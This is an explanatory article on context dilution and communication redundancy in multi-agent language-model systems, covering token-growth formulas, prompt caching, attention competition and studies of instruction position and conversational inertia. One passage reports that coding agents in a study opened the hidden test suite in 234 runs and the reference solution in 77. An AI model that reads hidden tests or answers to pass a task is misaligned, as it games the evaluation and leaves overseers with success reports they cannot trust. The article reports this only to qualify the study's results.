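# Context dilution and communication redundancy in multi-agent systems of language models

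## What are context dilution and communication redundancy?

Context dilution and communication redundancy are two problems of multi-agent systems, in which two or more language-model agents work on one task and exchange text or files. Context dilution happens when task-critical information loses influence as other text accumulates in what an agent reads. Communication redundancy is message passing that a designer could remove without lowering the quality of the result. In the usual account of how the two connect, agents accumulate long and repetitive conversation histories, the original task description and its constraints end up deep inside them, and every added agent or round makes this worse. Zhang, Tian and Zhang (2026), in *Enhancing Multi-Agent Communication through Attention Steering with Context Relevance*, take this account from earlier work and propose a fix based on it, though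 some of the experimental evidence doesn't fit the account.

Suppose a school wants to buy 30 laptops and gives the job to three agents. One collects the teachers' requirements, one searches suppliers and one handles finance. Only the finance agent's instructions include a hard limit of $24,000 for the whole order. In round one, the finance agent tells the others about the limit in one sentence of a longer message. Over the next two rounds, all three agents restate the plan, adding a better screen and a longer warranty, and they settle on 30 laptops at $780 each with a $90 warranty on every one. The total is $26,100, which exceeds the limit even though the sentence stating it was in the transcript throughout.

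### What a model reads

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which may be whole words, parts of words, single characters or punctuation marks. According to OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens*, a token is about three quarters of an English word, so a 300-token message is about 225 words. The ratio varies by model. A million tokens hold about 555,000 words on Anthropic's newer models and about 750,000 on its older ones, according to *Claude Fable 5.1*, the company's page on a model released in September 2026.

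The context is all the text a model receives for one call, and the context window is the maximum amount it can take. Anthropic's *Context windows* compares the window to a working memory and lists sizes of up to a million tokens. The model's output must also fit in the window, including any reasoning it writes before the visible answer.

A model retains nothing from one call to the next, so Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* tells developers to send the full conversational history with each request. (A newer option, still in beta, lets Anthropic's servers hold the conversation for a few minutes so that developers don't have to resend it.) The history can also include replies that developers inserted and the model never wrote. In a team of agents, software therefore decides what each model sees, and a model can't use a message that is left out of its call.

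An agent is a language model that runs in a loop with its own instructions, memory and often tools, such as web search. *MarkovSim* (Lei, Chen and Zhang, 2026) uses the common name "harness" for the software around the model. A turn is one reasoning step and response by one agent, and a round is one cycle in which every active agent may read messages and reply. In round three, the supplier agent has access to the spending limit only if the harness has included the finance agent's message, or a restatement of it, in the model's input for that turn.

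Lei and colleagues point out that a growing history can cause failure in two ways. It can outgrow the context window and stop the work, or it can degrade the model's performance well before that. The laptop case is the second kind. If each message has 300 tokens, the agents start round three with a history of six messages, or 1,800 tokens, which is a tiny part of a modern window. The limit takes up perhaps 15 of those tokens, less than 1%.

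### Who receives whose messages

A team's topology is the pattern of who receives messages from whom. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared single agents with independent, centralized, decentralized and hybrid teams. Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Deliberative Illusion*, ran discussions with all-to-all, binary-tree and chain topologies. Group chats add a controller that decides who speaks next. *Beyond tokens* (2026), a survey of how agents communicate, includes this role in its general description of multi-agent systems.

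| Arrangement | Who receives what | What can happen to the spending limit |
|---|---|---|
| Independent agents with an aggregator | Agents work alone; an aggregator collects their answers | Two of the three agents plan without it |
| Orchestrator with workers (centralized) | An orchestrator divides the task among workers and combines their results | The orchestrator omits it from the supplier agent's assignment |
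| All-to-all discussion (decentralized) | Every agent receives every other agent's messages | Everyone receives it, along with everything else |
| Hybrid | An orchestrator, plus some direct links between workers | A direct message can supply what the assignment omitted |
| Chain | Each agent passes its output to the next | One agent in the middle drops it, and nobody further down receives it |
| Tree | Messages travel along branches | An agent at a fork drops it for a whole branch |
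| Group chat | Agents write into a common transcript; a controller picks the next speaker | It stays in the transcript but slips further back |

In Kim and colleagues' independent teams, the aggregator joined the answers without comparing them, so its output could include both an over-budget plan and the sentence that ruled it out. All-to-all discussion is often a debate, in which agents answer, read each other's answers and revise over several rounds.

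Commercial systems use these arrangements too. In Anthropic's Research product, a lead agent delegates to specialized subagents that work in parallel. Anthropic wrote that multi-agent systems were at the time a poor fit for tasks in which all agents must share the same context.

Topology does not determine how far back an agent can read. In Zhang and colleagues' formulation, an agent receives everything that it and all agents with a path to it have produced in earlier rounds. *PACE* (2026), a study that tries to separate the effects of coordination from those of extra computing, also considers a leaner rule, under which each agent from round two on reads only its prompt and the other agents' messages from the previous round. In the laptop example, full history keeps the limit from round one in every context in round three, however crowded those contexts are. Under the leaner rule, the requirements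 and supplier agents no longer have the limit in their contexts by round three, unless an agent repeated it in round two. The leaner rule also limits the total amount of reading as rounds accumulate.

### How the two failures differ

Dilution concerns how much a fact still influences an agent that has a lot of other text in its context. Redundancy concerns whether the team would have done as well without certain messages. Either can occur without the other, but they often occur together, since three restatements of the laptop plan add little and also crowd the limit.

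Suppose the supplier agent sends accurate specifications for twelve docking stations. The message repeats nothing, because nobody has seen the specifications before, but it may still draw the discussion away from the total cost. *Dynamic Attentional Context Scoping* (Patel, 2026) measured a similar effect, which it calls context pollution. An orchestrator answered questions from three to ten agents working on mostly unrelated jobs. When its context held every agent's task notes at once, between 28% and 57% of its answers to one agent contained key terms from another agent's task. When it held the asking agent's full notes and only short summaries of the rest, the share was between 0% and 14%. The agents were scripts and the answers were scored by keywords, so the percentages are weak evidence about the size of the effect in working systems, but its direction is plausible. The text that interfered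 with the answers was valid and, for some agent, necessary.

Repetition can also be useful. If the finance agent ends each message with "the limit is still $24,000", a program that looks for duplicate text will flag those lines first, though they may be the most useful ones in the transcript. Some evidence for this comes from conversations between one person and one model. *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human–AI Conversations* (2026) describes a method in which a separate analyzer restates the task from the user's messages alone, checks the model's earlier replies against it, and either appends this analysis or rebuilds the context from the restated task. On three of four tasks in the Lost in Conversation test, the method closed 55% to 84% of the gap between the full history and an ideal reference condition. The gain can't be attributed to repetition alone, because the method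 also checks old replies and sometimes discards them. A faithful summary of the history did not produce the same gain, though, and in tasks with stateful tools no version of the method beat the full history.

### What "dilution" can mean

Researchers use the word, or closely related words, for at least three different things, any of which could have caused the overspent laptop budget.

One is a shortage of tokens for reasoning. Kim and colleagues gave teams and single agents the same total token budget, so tokens that agents used for messages were not available for working on the problem. The finance agent may have the limit and every price in its context but run out of tokens before it adds up the order. *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (Chu and Shen, 2026) describes an experiment in which an observer could easily mistake this shortage for a problem with the context. One agent held a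 table of 1,024 yes-or-no entries, another knew which entry they needed, and a final model received the whole table, compressed to fit within 256 tokens. That model answered 22 of 25 cases correctly when it was allowed 4,096 tokens for reasoning, and all 25 when it was allowed 32,768 with the same prompts. Three cases is a small difference, but no fact was missing in any of them.

Context dilution can also mean that a model makes weaker use of a fact that is still in its context, even with tokens to spare. This sense is closest to the ordinary meaning of "dilution". *HyMem* (2026), which proposes a memory system for agents on long tasks, uses the term for the way raw tool outputs, retries and intermediate deliberation obscure the few lines that matter for planning. In this case, the supplier agent still has the $24,000 sentence in its context but produces a plan for $26,100. It would have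 stayed within the limit if the same sentence had been in a shorter transcript. To show dilution in this sense, an experimenter has to hold the fact and the reasoning budget constant and change only the surrounding text.

A fact can also disappear from what agents pass on, which Wan and colleagues call factual attrition. They give each agent some of the facts about an issue and a starting opinion, let the agents discuss for several rounds, and check after each round which facts still appear in the agents' messages. They score the team as a whole, counting a fact as present if any agent still mentions it, and also score each agent against the facts it was given. An agent that has stopped mentioning the limit may still have it in its instructions, so factual attrition does not show that the agent has lost access to the fact. Whether the other agents still have access depends on the history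 rule. Under full history they can still find the limit in the messages from round one, but under the last-round rule, one round in which no agent mentions it removes it from their contexts.

Chu and Shen similarly distinguish selection (whether the sender picks out and transmits the relevant evidence) from utilization (whether the recipient uses it correctly). The distinction matters in practice because a supplier agent that never received the limit will not recover it by reasoning for longer.

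### What "redundancy" can mean

In its simplest sense, communication redundancy is repeated text. Kim and colleagues define a redundancy rate as the average similarity of the agents' outputs. Software turns each output into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its content, and computes how closely the vectors point in the same direction. Three agents that all write "30 laptops at $780 with warranty" would score high even if each had checked the figure separately, so Kim and colleagues also treat the rate as a measure of agreement.

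In a stricter sense, a message is redundant if it has no effect on the result. This is the sense used in the definition at the start, and its formal version belongs with the experiments that remove messages. *LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems over Wireless Networks* (2026) describes redundant messages as ones that add little new information for the receiver, and notes that similar content does not determine what a message contributes to the receiver's next decision. For example, the finance agent's reminder nearly copies an earlier message, but it might have saved the order. A paragraph from the requirements agent on the color of the laptop bags may be entirely new and still change nothing.

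Duplicated work can happen even between agents that exchange no messages. *The Orchestrator's Tax*, an article on the programmer Martin Fowler's website, describes two coding agents that each build the same understanding of a codebase from scratch. In the school's team, two agents might look up the same supplier's prices. The second lookup is wasted if both find the correct price, but it is a useful check if one agent has misread the page. Kim and colleagues found a weak positive link between redundancy and performance in larger teams. It is unclear which kind of redundancy they mean, because they use one symbol for both the similarity of outputs and the share of subtasks that more than one agent performs. They report values from 0.41 for centralized teams to 0.50 for decentralized ones.

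*PACE* applies the word to the agents' inputs instead. It uses "contextual redundancy" for cases where the agents' private material adds nothing about the answer beyond what all of them already have, for example because everyone received the same prompt. Discussion then cannot bring in new information, although it might still help agents correct each other's mistakes. The laptop team is not redundant in this way, since one agent starts with a fact that the others need. Because the terms have several meanings, the later sections state which of these things each study measured.

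## How fast does the conversation grow as agents and rounds are added?

A bigger team makes more calls to the model, and each call includes more text, so the total text processed grows faster than in proportion to the team's size. How much faster depends mostly on the history rule, which determines whether agents receive everything written so far or only the latest messages.

### Counting the tokens

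Suppose K agents work for T rounds and each makes one call per round. Every call starts with a prompt of c tokens (the task and the agent's instructions) and produces a message of m tokens. The KT calls then use KT(c + m) tokens, not counting the messages agents read from one another.

Under the leaner, last-round rule, K agents read K − 1 messages each in every round after the first. There are T − 1 such rounds, so the total is

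KT(c + m) + (T − 1)K(K − 1)m

*PACE* counts the reading in a debate this way. *Multi-Agent Debate with Memory Masking* (2026) also counts each agent rereading its own last message, which changes K(K − 1) to K². In both counts, the reading grows with the square of the number of agents and in proportion to the number of rounds.

Under full history, agents start round t with K(t − 1) earlier messages, their own included. All K agents read them, so round t adds K²(t − 1)m tokens. Over T rounds the t − 1 terms add up to T(T − 1)/2, and the total becomes

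KT(c + m) + K²T(T − 1)m/2

Wu, Sun and colleagues (2026) derive the same second term in *Cross-Modal Memory Compression for Efficient Multi-Agent Debate*. It grows with the square of the number of agents and, beyond a few rounds, roughly with the square of the number of rounds.

The table applies both formulas to prompts of 200 tokens and messages of 300.

| Team | Calls | Total tokens, last round only | Total tokens, full history | Prompt's share of an agent's last input, full history |
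|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 agents, 2 rounds | 6 | 4,800 | 5,700 | 18% |
| 6 agents, 2 rounds | 12 | 15,000 | 16,800 | 10% |
| 3 agents, 4 rounds | 12 | 11,400 | 22,200 | 7% |
| 6 agents, 4 rounds | 24 | 39,000 | 76,800 | under 4% |

From the first row to the last, the number of calls rises fourfold and the full-history total rises more than thirteenfold. In the last round, each agent reads the same prompt alongside 900 tokens of messages in the small team and 5,400 in the large team. Doubling the rounds increases the total more here than doubling the agents, because going from two rounds to four raises T(T − 1)/2 from 1 to 6.

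These totals add up the tokens from all the calls, so they are much larger than the input to any single call. Wu and colleagues report 59,200 tokens for three agents that debated grade-school math problems for five rounds, and write that the history no longer fit in the model's context window by the last round. If 59,200 is the total their formula describes, a message averaged about 660 tokens and each agent had about 7,900 tokens of history in round five. That would fit in most current windows many times over, so a team can use a very large number of tokens in total without any agent coming near its limit.

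### How much a fixed budget leaves for thinking

If the whole team shares a budget of B tokens, reading and thinking compete for it. *PACE* gives the allowance per call under full history as

B/(KT) − c − K(T − 1)m/2

or zero if the result is negative. The first term divides the budget equally among the calls. From that share, each call has to pay for its prompt and for the history, which is empty in round one and K(T − 1)m tokens long in the last round, so on average it is half of that. What remains must cover the agent's reasoning and also the message it writes, since the formula subtracts only what agents read.

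With a budget of 96,000 tokens, three agents working for two rounds have 16,000 − 200 − 450 = 15,350 tokens per call left after reading. Six agents working for four rounds have 4,000 − 200 − 2,700 = 1,100, and a 300-token message leaves 800 for reasoning. If the budget were halved to 48,000 tokens, the larger team would have nothing left, because its reading alone takes 69,600.

Whether 800 tokens are too few depends on the problem. Nguyen, Gupta and Le (2026), in *Think More or Read More?*, studied the same competition within a single call. They gave each agent a fixed window for both reading and writing and used the leaner history rule, so each additional agent left every agent m fewer tokens for reasoning. They compared this with a majority vote, which draws several independent answers from a model and takes the most common one. Voters read only the question and keep the rest of the window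 for reasoning.

At a window of 1,200 tokens, voting beat debate by 42 percentage points, or by about 14 excluding the settings where the reasoning allowance had hit its minimum. At 6,000 tokens the gap was below one point, and it stayed indistinguishable from zero for the model and math test that Nguyen and colleagues followed up to 32,000 tokens. They also moved the question to the end of the input, after the other agents' messages, and accuracy changed by less than 1% on average, so the question was unlikely to have become hard to find. The agents ran out of room to work on it, which is the first of the three senses of "dilution" described earlier. The models had between 3 and 12 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and a window of 1,200 tokens is far smaller than developers would normally choose today.

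### Debates on a fixed schedule

The formulas describe debates fairly well, because in a debate the designer decides who reads what and when. In *The Cost of Consensus*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) ran teams of ten copies of a small model for three rounds. In rounds two and three, every agent read shortened versions of the other nine agents' latest answers, while agents in a control group revised their own answers without seeing anyone else's. With Qwen2.5-7B on a set of hard arithmetic problems, the debaters used about five times as many prompt tokens per problem as the control group (15,812 versus 3,060), but produced nearly the same number of output tokens (2,428 versus 2,336).

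That doesn't hold for every model. Ministral-3-8B wrote a third more in debate than alone on the same problems, and almost twice as much on a set of science and logic questions. So although the formulas treat m as a constant, it can rise when agents have more to read, and the total then grows faster than predicted.

*The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), a later paper by the same two researchers, varied team size from 1 to 30 agents. Prompt tokens grew faster than linearly in debate and linearly in the control group. At 30 agents, their figures imply that debate used roughly 9 to 13 times as many prompt tokens as the control group, depending on the test. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026) compared debate with a vote over nine samples across 23 small models. The two methods generated about the same amount of text, but debate processed about ten times as much input and cost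 2.3 to 4.1 times as much in total.

Reading also makes a debate use more tokens than the same number of independent answers. *PACE* measured a debate with five agents and three rounds, which made 15 calls and used 19,571 tokens, enough for about 22 separate answers from the same model.

### Coding agents that decide when to write

Many working teams have no fixed schedule for messages. Agents write to whomever they choose, when they think it useful. The number of turns also depends on the team, and Kim and colleagues fitted a power law to it. *When Agents Coordinate* (Destefanis and Aste, 2026) provides the most detailed record of such teams, covering every message and nearly every file operation in 1,902 runs of coding agents. All the agents used Claude Sonnet 4.6, and any agent could write to any other.

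Destefanis and Aste used two kinds of task. In the distributed task, they split the specification of one Python function into four parts and distributed them among the agents without saying who held which part. In the chained task, each agent owned one or more consecutive steps of a data-processing pipeline and had to agree with its neighbors on what passed between them. The main experiments used teams of one, two, four or eight agents, with or without a named coordinator, and with shared files forbidden, allowed or mandatory. They ran each configuration ten times, and collected the data for teams without a coordinator twice to check how well the results repeated. They graded the code with a fixed set of tests.

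If every agent has to talk to every other, messages should grow with about the square of the team's size. The first measurements roughly fit this. On the distributed task, with files allowed, the average number of messages per run rose from 6.1 with two agents to 28.5 with four and 71.3 with eight. Destefanis and Aste express this growth as an exponent, which is 1 if doubling the team doubles the messages and 2 if it quadruples them. For the chained task, the exponent was 1.92 in the first collection and almost exactly the same in the second. For the distributed task, it was 1.76 in one collection and 2.44 in the other, with confidence intervals that don't overlap, even though the model and prompts were identical. One configuration of that task averaged 31.4 messages per run in one collection and 2.0 in the other. Measuring a team only once may therefore give a very unrepresentative number.

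Judging by the timestamps, most of this growth seems to come from agents contacting each other for the first time. As the distributed-task team grew from two agents to eight, the average number of messages from one agent to another fell from about three to 1.27, so the total rose only because there were more pairs. Most pairs also made contact early. In one collection of the distributed task, 90% of the pairs that would ever communicate had done so within the first fifth of the messaging period. With eight agents in the other collection, it took about three fifths. Destefanis and Aste did not analyze what the messages said. Messages also became shorter with every increase in team size, so the number of tokens agents wrote to each other grew more slowly than the number of messages.

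Some of the growth on the distributed task came from agents with nothing to contribute. The specification had only four parts, so half of an eight-agent team held none. Those four agents sent 62% of all messages in the eight-agent runs, 13.7 each against 8.4 for the agents that held a part, because they had to ask the others for everything. This looks like the clearest redundancy in the study, though nobody reran the teams without those messages. The distributed task also can't show how messaging scales beyond four agents, because any additional agents hold no part of the specification.

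Destefanis and Aste built longer chains to get around this. On a chain with sixteen steps, enough for every agent in a team of sixteen to have one, teams of four, eight and sixteen agents sent 21.4, 47.0 and 46.8 messages per run. The exponent between eight and sixteen agents was 0.00, with a 95% interval from −0.34 to 0.34. Messages to a single agent fell from 34.6 to 12.2, while broadcasts to the whole team rose from 12.3 to 34.0. Twelve of the twenty largest teams used only broadcasts.

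Destefanis and Aste conclude that adding agents to the largest teams requires no extra messaging. This holds for messages sent but not for messages received, because each broadcast in a team of sixteen goes to fifteen agents. If every agent collects every broadcast, the eight-agent teams delivered about 121 copies per run (34.6 direct messages plus 12.3 broadcasts to 7 agents each), and the sixteen-agent teams delivered about 522 (12.2 direct messages plus 34.0 broadcasts to 15 agents each). The average agent then received about 15 messages in the smaller team and 33 in the larger one. Shorter messages would offset some of that increase, but the context each agent has to process probably kept growing after the number of messages sent had stopped rising.

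The type of task mattered at least as much as the number of agents. Destefanis and Aste counted two agents as lasting partners if at least one had written to the other twice or more. With eight agents, the average agent had 5.5 lasting partners out of a possible seven on the distributed task and 3.0 on the chained one. With sixteen agents on the chained task, the average was 0.28 out of fifteen. An all-to-all formula is a reasonable first estimate for a team that has to assemble one shared specification, but it greatly overstates one-to-one traffic in a pipeline. Both tasks were small and synthetic, so the exponents may not hold for real software projects.

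### More tokens, not always more harm

On the distributed task, messages rose nearly twelvefold across the three team sizes, from 6.1 to 71.3, with no sign that this hurt the result, since all ten runs succeeded at each size. The success rates call for some caution because the agents could access the hidden tests. Across the main experiments, they opened the test suite in 234 runs and the reference solution in 77.

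A chain with eight steps shows the opposite pattern. Nine of ten runs succeeded with two agents and nine of ten with four, but all ten failed with eight. The larger teams sent more messages, but every failure came from the same disagreement about whether to round the figures at each step or once at the end. In the smaller teams, one agent handled both of the steps involved and knew both halves of the rounding rule. With eight agents, two agents each knew only one half. Rounding came up in all ten runs, but no agent settled the question. Dividing the work both increased the messaging and caused the disagreement, so a correlation between message counts and failure would have been misleading.

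Results from debates are also mixed. In *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, groups of 30 debaters scored within two percentage points of the control group on all three tests, despite the extra text in their prompts. *The Cost of Consensus* also tested agents that were given reasoning about unrelated problems instead of their teammates' answers. On the arithmetic problems, this raised Qwen's prompt tokens from 3,060 to 11,073, and its accuracy was 63.2%, compared with 61.0% for the control group. Ministral's accuracy fell from 48.3% to 31.3%. Similar extra text was harmless to one small model and very damaging to the other, so the damage can't be predicted from a token count without knowing something about the model.

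### What caching changes

Token counts also overstate the price of a long history, because model providers offer prompt caching. *Silent and Costly* (2026) explains that when a new prompt begins with exactly the same text as an earlier one, the provider reuses the stored computation for that text and charges roughly a tenth of the usual price for it. Caching works well for conversations that grow only at the end. *TurnCost* (2026) points out that a token added early is still charged again on every later turn, but at the cached rate.

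*An Empirical Cost Attribution of Context-Compression Gateways in Multi-Turn Coding Agents* (2026) uses prices of $3 per million new input tokens, $0.30 per million cached input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. At those prices, the debate with six agents, four rounds and full history costs about 32 cents without caching and 22 cents with it. (This ignores the minimum prompt length that providers require for caching, which inputs this short might not reach.) With caching, only the newest round of messages is charged at the full rate, so full-price input grows in proportion to the number of rounds, and the input that grows with the square of the number of rounds is charged at the cached rate. Full-price input still grows with the square of the number of agents, because every agent must read every new message once at full price.

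Caching also narrows the price advantage of a shorter history. Under the last-round rule, the same team reads 31,800 tokens instead of 69,600. But new messages replace old ones, and *Context Has a Price* (2026) notes that a change to earlier text forfeits the discount on everything after it. Only the 200-token prompt stays cached, so the debate costs about 19 cents, a saving of 12% even though the team reads less than half as many tokens.

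The discount doesn't change what is in the context. The provider avoids reprocessing the old text, but the model still generates its next message with all of that text in front of it, and the laptop team's spending limit is as deep in the transcript as before. In Destefanis and Aste's eight-agent runs on the distributed task, with files allowed, agents reread about 10.5 million cached tokens per run. The direct messages totaled only about 10,500 tokens as written, so nearly all of that volume was earlier context, including code and tool output, that was reread repeatedly. Shared files reduced the volume somewhat. *PACE* recommends that researchers who report a count weighted by cache prices also give the raw count, because the weighted count measures cost rather than how much the agents had to read.

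## Why does a longer conversation make a model worse at its task?

Developers call the loss of quality that comes with longer input "context rot". *Context Compaction Theory* (Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) defines a model's effective context window as the length beyond which this loss becomes unacceptable. The effective window is often much shorter than the advertised one. The amount of text is only one possible cause, and when the task is simply finding a fact, the kind of text seems to matter more. Most of the evidence comes from experiments that gave one model a prepared input, not from working teams of models.

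### Attention spread over more text

To produce a token, a model combines information from the tokens before it, giving each a weight. These weights are called attention. They add up to 1, so any text that gains weight takes it from other text. The weight on a fact is

a* = e^(s*) / (e^(s*) + Σ e^(s_j))

where s* is a score for how well the fact matches the current query and the s_j are the scores of everything else. Suppose e^(s*) is 1,000 for the laptop team's spending limit. A thousand unrelated tokens at 0.1 each add only 100 to the denominator, so the limit keeps 91% of the attention. Two rival budget figures at 900 each would then cut its share to 34%.

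Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, tested this idea on five open models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters. Each input contained a sentence such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" and ended with a question about that code. Liu held the length and the sentence's position constant and varied the rest of the text. With neutral filler (random numbers, random words or one repeated sentence), Qwen2.5-1.5B answered at least 96% of questions correctly at every length from 8,000 to 32,000 tokens. When the rest of the text was sentences of the same form with other codes, it answered 11% to 21% correctly.

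Most of the drop in the probability of the correct answer came from sentences that gave a different code for the same word. In inputs of 2,048 tokens, one such sentence reduced the probability to about a quarter of its value in a short input, and six or more reduced it to about a thirtieth. Sentences about other words had little effect, but Liu could check this only in shorter inputs, because every input of 4,096 tokens or more contained at least one conflicting sentence.

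Liu also measured how much attention the correct sentence received in each of 126,473 trials. Depending on the model, this attention explained 35% to 58% of the variation in the loss, while length explained 2% to 8%. Liu did not manipulate the attention directly, so the result is a correlation.

If the result carries over to teams, repeating the spending limit accurately should do little harm. A message such as "our budget is $26,100" would introduce a competing figure, and agents that keep revising their figures produce many such messages.

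### Whether length hurts by itself

Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, reached a different conclusion. They split ordinary test problems into evidence and a question, and put up to 30,000 tokens of Paul Graham's essays between the two. Llama-3.1-8B could still recite the evidence word for word for 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems, but its accuracy fell by 24.2%. Accuracy also fell when Du and colleagues replaced the essays with blank space, and when they masked the filler, which hides it from the model's attention but leaves a gap in the numbering of positions. The larger commercial models generally lost less. With 30,000 tokens of blank space, GPT-4o's accuracy dropped 7 points on grade-school math and 1 point on the multiple-choice problems.

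Liu repeated the masking test and also found large drops in accuracy on multiple-choice questions. On the secret-code task, however, masking the filler lowered Qwen2.5-1.5B's score by 46 points at 32,000 tokens, while leaving the same filler visible did not lower it. Liu attributes this to the long positional gaps that masking creates, which models never encounter in training. Blank space is also unusual input. The same model answered 59.1% of multiple-choice questions correctly without filler. At 4,096 tokens, it answered 57.5% correctly with neutral text as filler and 36.0% with blank space.

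The masking and blank-space tests probably overstate how much length hurts performance. This objection doesn't apply to the essays, which were ordinary visible text. Small models seem able to find a fact among thousands of unrelated tokens but may still reason less well with it.

More recent models appear to be less affected by unrelated text. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) describes a test on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, in which researchers padded the prompt with other puzzles, without their solutions. When the input grew from about 99,000 to 790,000 tokens, GPT-5.5's accuracy fell from 44.2% to 42.0% and GPT-5.4's from 28.2% to 24.6%. Neither drop was statistically significant. Because the comparison starts at 99,000 tokens, it can't show how much the first 99,000 lowered accuracy.

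### Where a fact or instruction sits

In 2023, N. F. Liu and colleagues found that models used facts at the beginning or end of a long input better than facts in the middle. According to *The Cognitive Divergence* (2026), the models tested included GPT-3.5-Turbo and Claude 1.3, and accuracy dropped by more than 30% when the facts were in the middle.

This finding is now largely out of date. Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, retested 50 published results on 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026 and classify this one as expired, meaning that, on the fitted trend, no more than a fifth of the original effect remained by September 2026. Individual models can still show a strong effect. *General Decision Models* (2026), for example, reports the same dip in all three models it tested at 4,000 to 16,000 tokens.

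Jin, Kuang and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Primitives*, studied the effect of an instruction's position. They were concerned with agents that forget early tasks as they pick up extra ones during a long interaction, but they tested a simpler case. They gave Qwen3-8B 351 questions about long documents, with an instruction to answer in Chinese inserted at one point in the document. They passed the material on either as text or as a key-value cache, which holds the intermediate results a model stores as it reads.

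| | No instruction | At the beginning | In the middle | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text: question answered correctly | 51.6% | 51.3% | 51.0% | 50.4% |
| Text: instruction followed | – | 82.9% | 15.6% | 100.0% |
| Cache: question answered correctly | 61.3% | 61.0% | 60.4% | 61.3% |
| Cache: instruction followed | – | 88.9% | 73.3% | 100.0% |

With text, when the instruction was in the middle, the model followed it in fewer than one in six cases. The model's accuracy on the main question hardly changed, so a developer who checked only the answers would not have noticed the problem.

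Position can't be the whole explanation, though, because the instruction was in the same place in both conditions. Something else must have differed if, as Jin and colleagues assume, a model continues in nearly the same way from a cache as from the text the cache encodes. Ignoring an instruction inside a document is also not always a mistake, since developers train models to resist instructions that outsiders hide there.

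### Competing instructions

In Jin and colleagues' test, the model could obey both instructions at once. Conversations often contain requests that are harder to reconcile, or a new request that seems to replace an old one. OpenAI acknowledges in *GPT-6 Astra*, its announcement of a model released in September 2026, that earlier models sometimes treated a message sent during a task as a new goal and lost track of the original request or its constraints. OpenAI writes that the new model keeps track of the broader task, but gives no figures. Queen and Zou found that models still have difficulty with instructions spread over several turns, though less than before.

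The laptop team could have this problem. If the requirements agent writes "make sure every laptop has the better screen", that message is also an instruction, and it is more recent than the spending limit.

### Plausible but irrelevant text

Jin and colleagues also tested how well a model continues another's work containing unrelated material. They collected 100 grade-school math problems that Qwen3-8B had solved, cut the reasoning to 6,000 tokens, inserted sentences from the solutions to other problems, and gave the result to a second copy of the model to finish.

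| Inserted sentences | 0 | 1 | 3 | 10 | 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with text | 100% | 91% | 73% | 47% | 40% |
| Accuracy with cache | 100% | 100% | 100% | 93% | 77% |

Twenty-five sentences probably add only a few hundred tokens to the input, so the extra length can't explain a loss of 60 points. The inserted sentences looked like part of the solution and contained numbers from other problems, which makes them similar to Liu's rival codes. By contrast, the ARC-AGI padding added almost 700,000 tokens with little effect, perhaps because each extra puzzle was clearly separate from the one to be solved. (The models were also much stronger.)

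The second copy may also have failed in some cases because it ran short of tokens for reasoning, as in the debates with small windows described earlier. It had only 5,000 tokens to finish the problem, and it may have used many of them to sort out the contradictions.

### Imitation of earlier turns

Models are good at continuing a pattern from a few examples. In a long task, a model can imitate its own earlier replies in the same way, even if they were mistakes. Wan, Cao and colleagues (2026) call this tendency conversational inertia in *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents*.

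Researchers found signs in the attention weights that the model was copying its earlier replies. For instance, the tenth token of a new reply gave unusually high weight to tokens around the tenth position in earlier replies, as though they were a template. As the history grew, attention to the model's own replies rose steadily, while attention to the user's input stayed about the same.

Wan, Cao and colleagues then ran agents in eight environments, including a maze, web shopping and the number game 2048, with four ways of handling the history. The full version kept everything. The windowed version kept the latest six exchanges. The clipped version let the history grow to twelve exchanges, cut it back to the latest one, and let it grow again. The summarized version made the same cuts but replaced the deleted part with a summary written by a model. These are the average scores:

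| History | Qwen3-8B | Llama3.1-8B | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 54.4 | 48.3 | 64.6 |
| Windowed | 64.9 | 58.6 | 66.0 |
| Clipped | 68.9 | 59.2 | 71.1 |
| Summarized | 68.8 | 57.9 | 67.5 |

Every model had its lowest average score with the full history. In the maze, Qwen scored 39.0 with the full history and 83.0 with the clipped one. The summaries brought no further improvement on average, which suggests that much of the benefit came from deleting old replies. The comparison slightly favors the shorter histories, because Wan, Cao and colleagues tuned the settings for each of them, while the full history had no settings to tune.

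Clipping also beat windowing when the average input length was the same. On BrowseComp, a test of difficult web research, agents scored 29.3 with clipping, where the history alternated between six and twelve exchanges, and 23.4 with windowing, where it stayed at nine. Average length can't explain this difference, but that doesn't mean imitation does.

For a more direct test, Wan, Cao and colleagues fine-tuned the two open models to prefer actions they had chosen with a short history over those chosen with a long one. In Qwen, this reduced the copying pattern in attention by 11% and raised the full-history score from 54.4 to 59.0. Imitation is therefore probably part of the problem, but the same trained model still scored much higher, 72.5, with a clipped history. Llama's full-history score did not improve.

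Deleting history makes an agent perform worse when it needs something from that history. GPT-4o-mini did best with the full history in web shopping and simulated household tasks. For the laptop team, clipping would remove the spending limit along with the outdated plans.

### How much have newer models improved?

Tests from the first half of 2026 still found substantial losses. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) compared 26 models on questions about documents. When the context grew from 32,000 to 128,000 tokens, the median loss was 10.4 percentage points. Most models also made up answers more often when asked about things the documents didn't contain.

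*ATLAS* (Huang, Wang et al., 2026) tested 26 models on inputs from 8,000 to a million tokens. Models' combined scores for all lengths up to a million tokens were on average 24.3% lower than their combined scores for lengths up to 128,000. The loss ranged from 8.5% for Claude Opus 4.6 to 60.5% for GLM-4.7 without reasoning. It also depended on the task. GPT-5.2's retrieval score fell from 88.2 to 47.3, but it still scored 98.0 at learning from examples in the input. Some of the average loss comes from truncation. When an input exceeded a model's window, Huang and colleagues cut text out of the middle, so the model may never have received the facts it needed.

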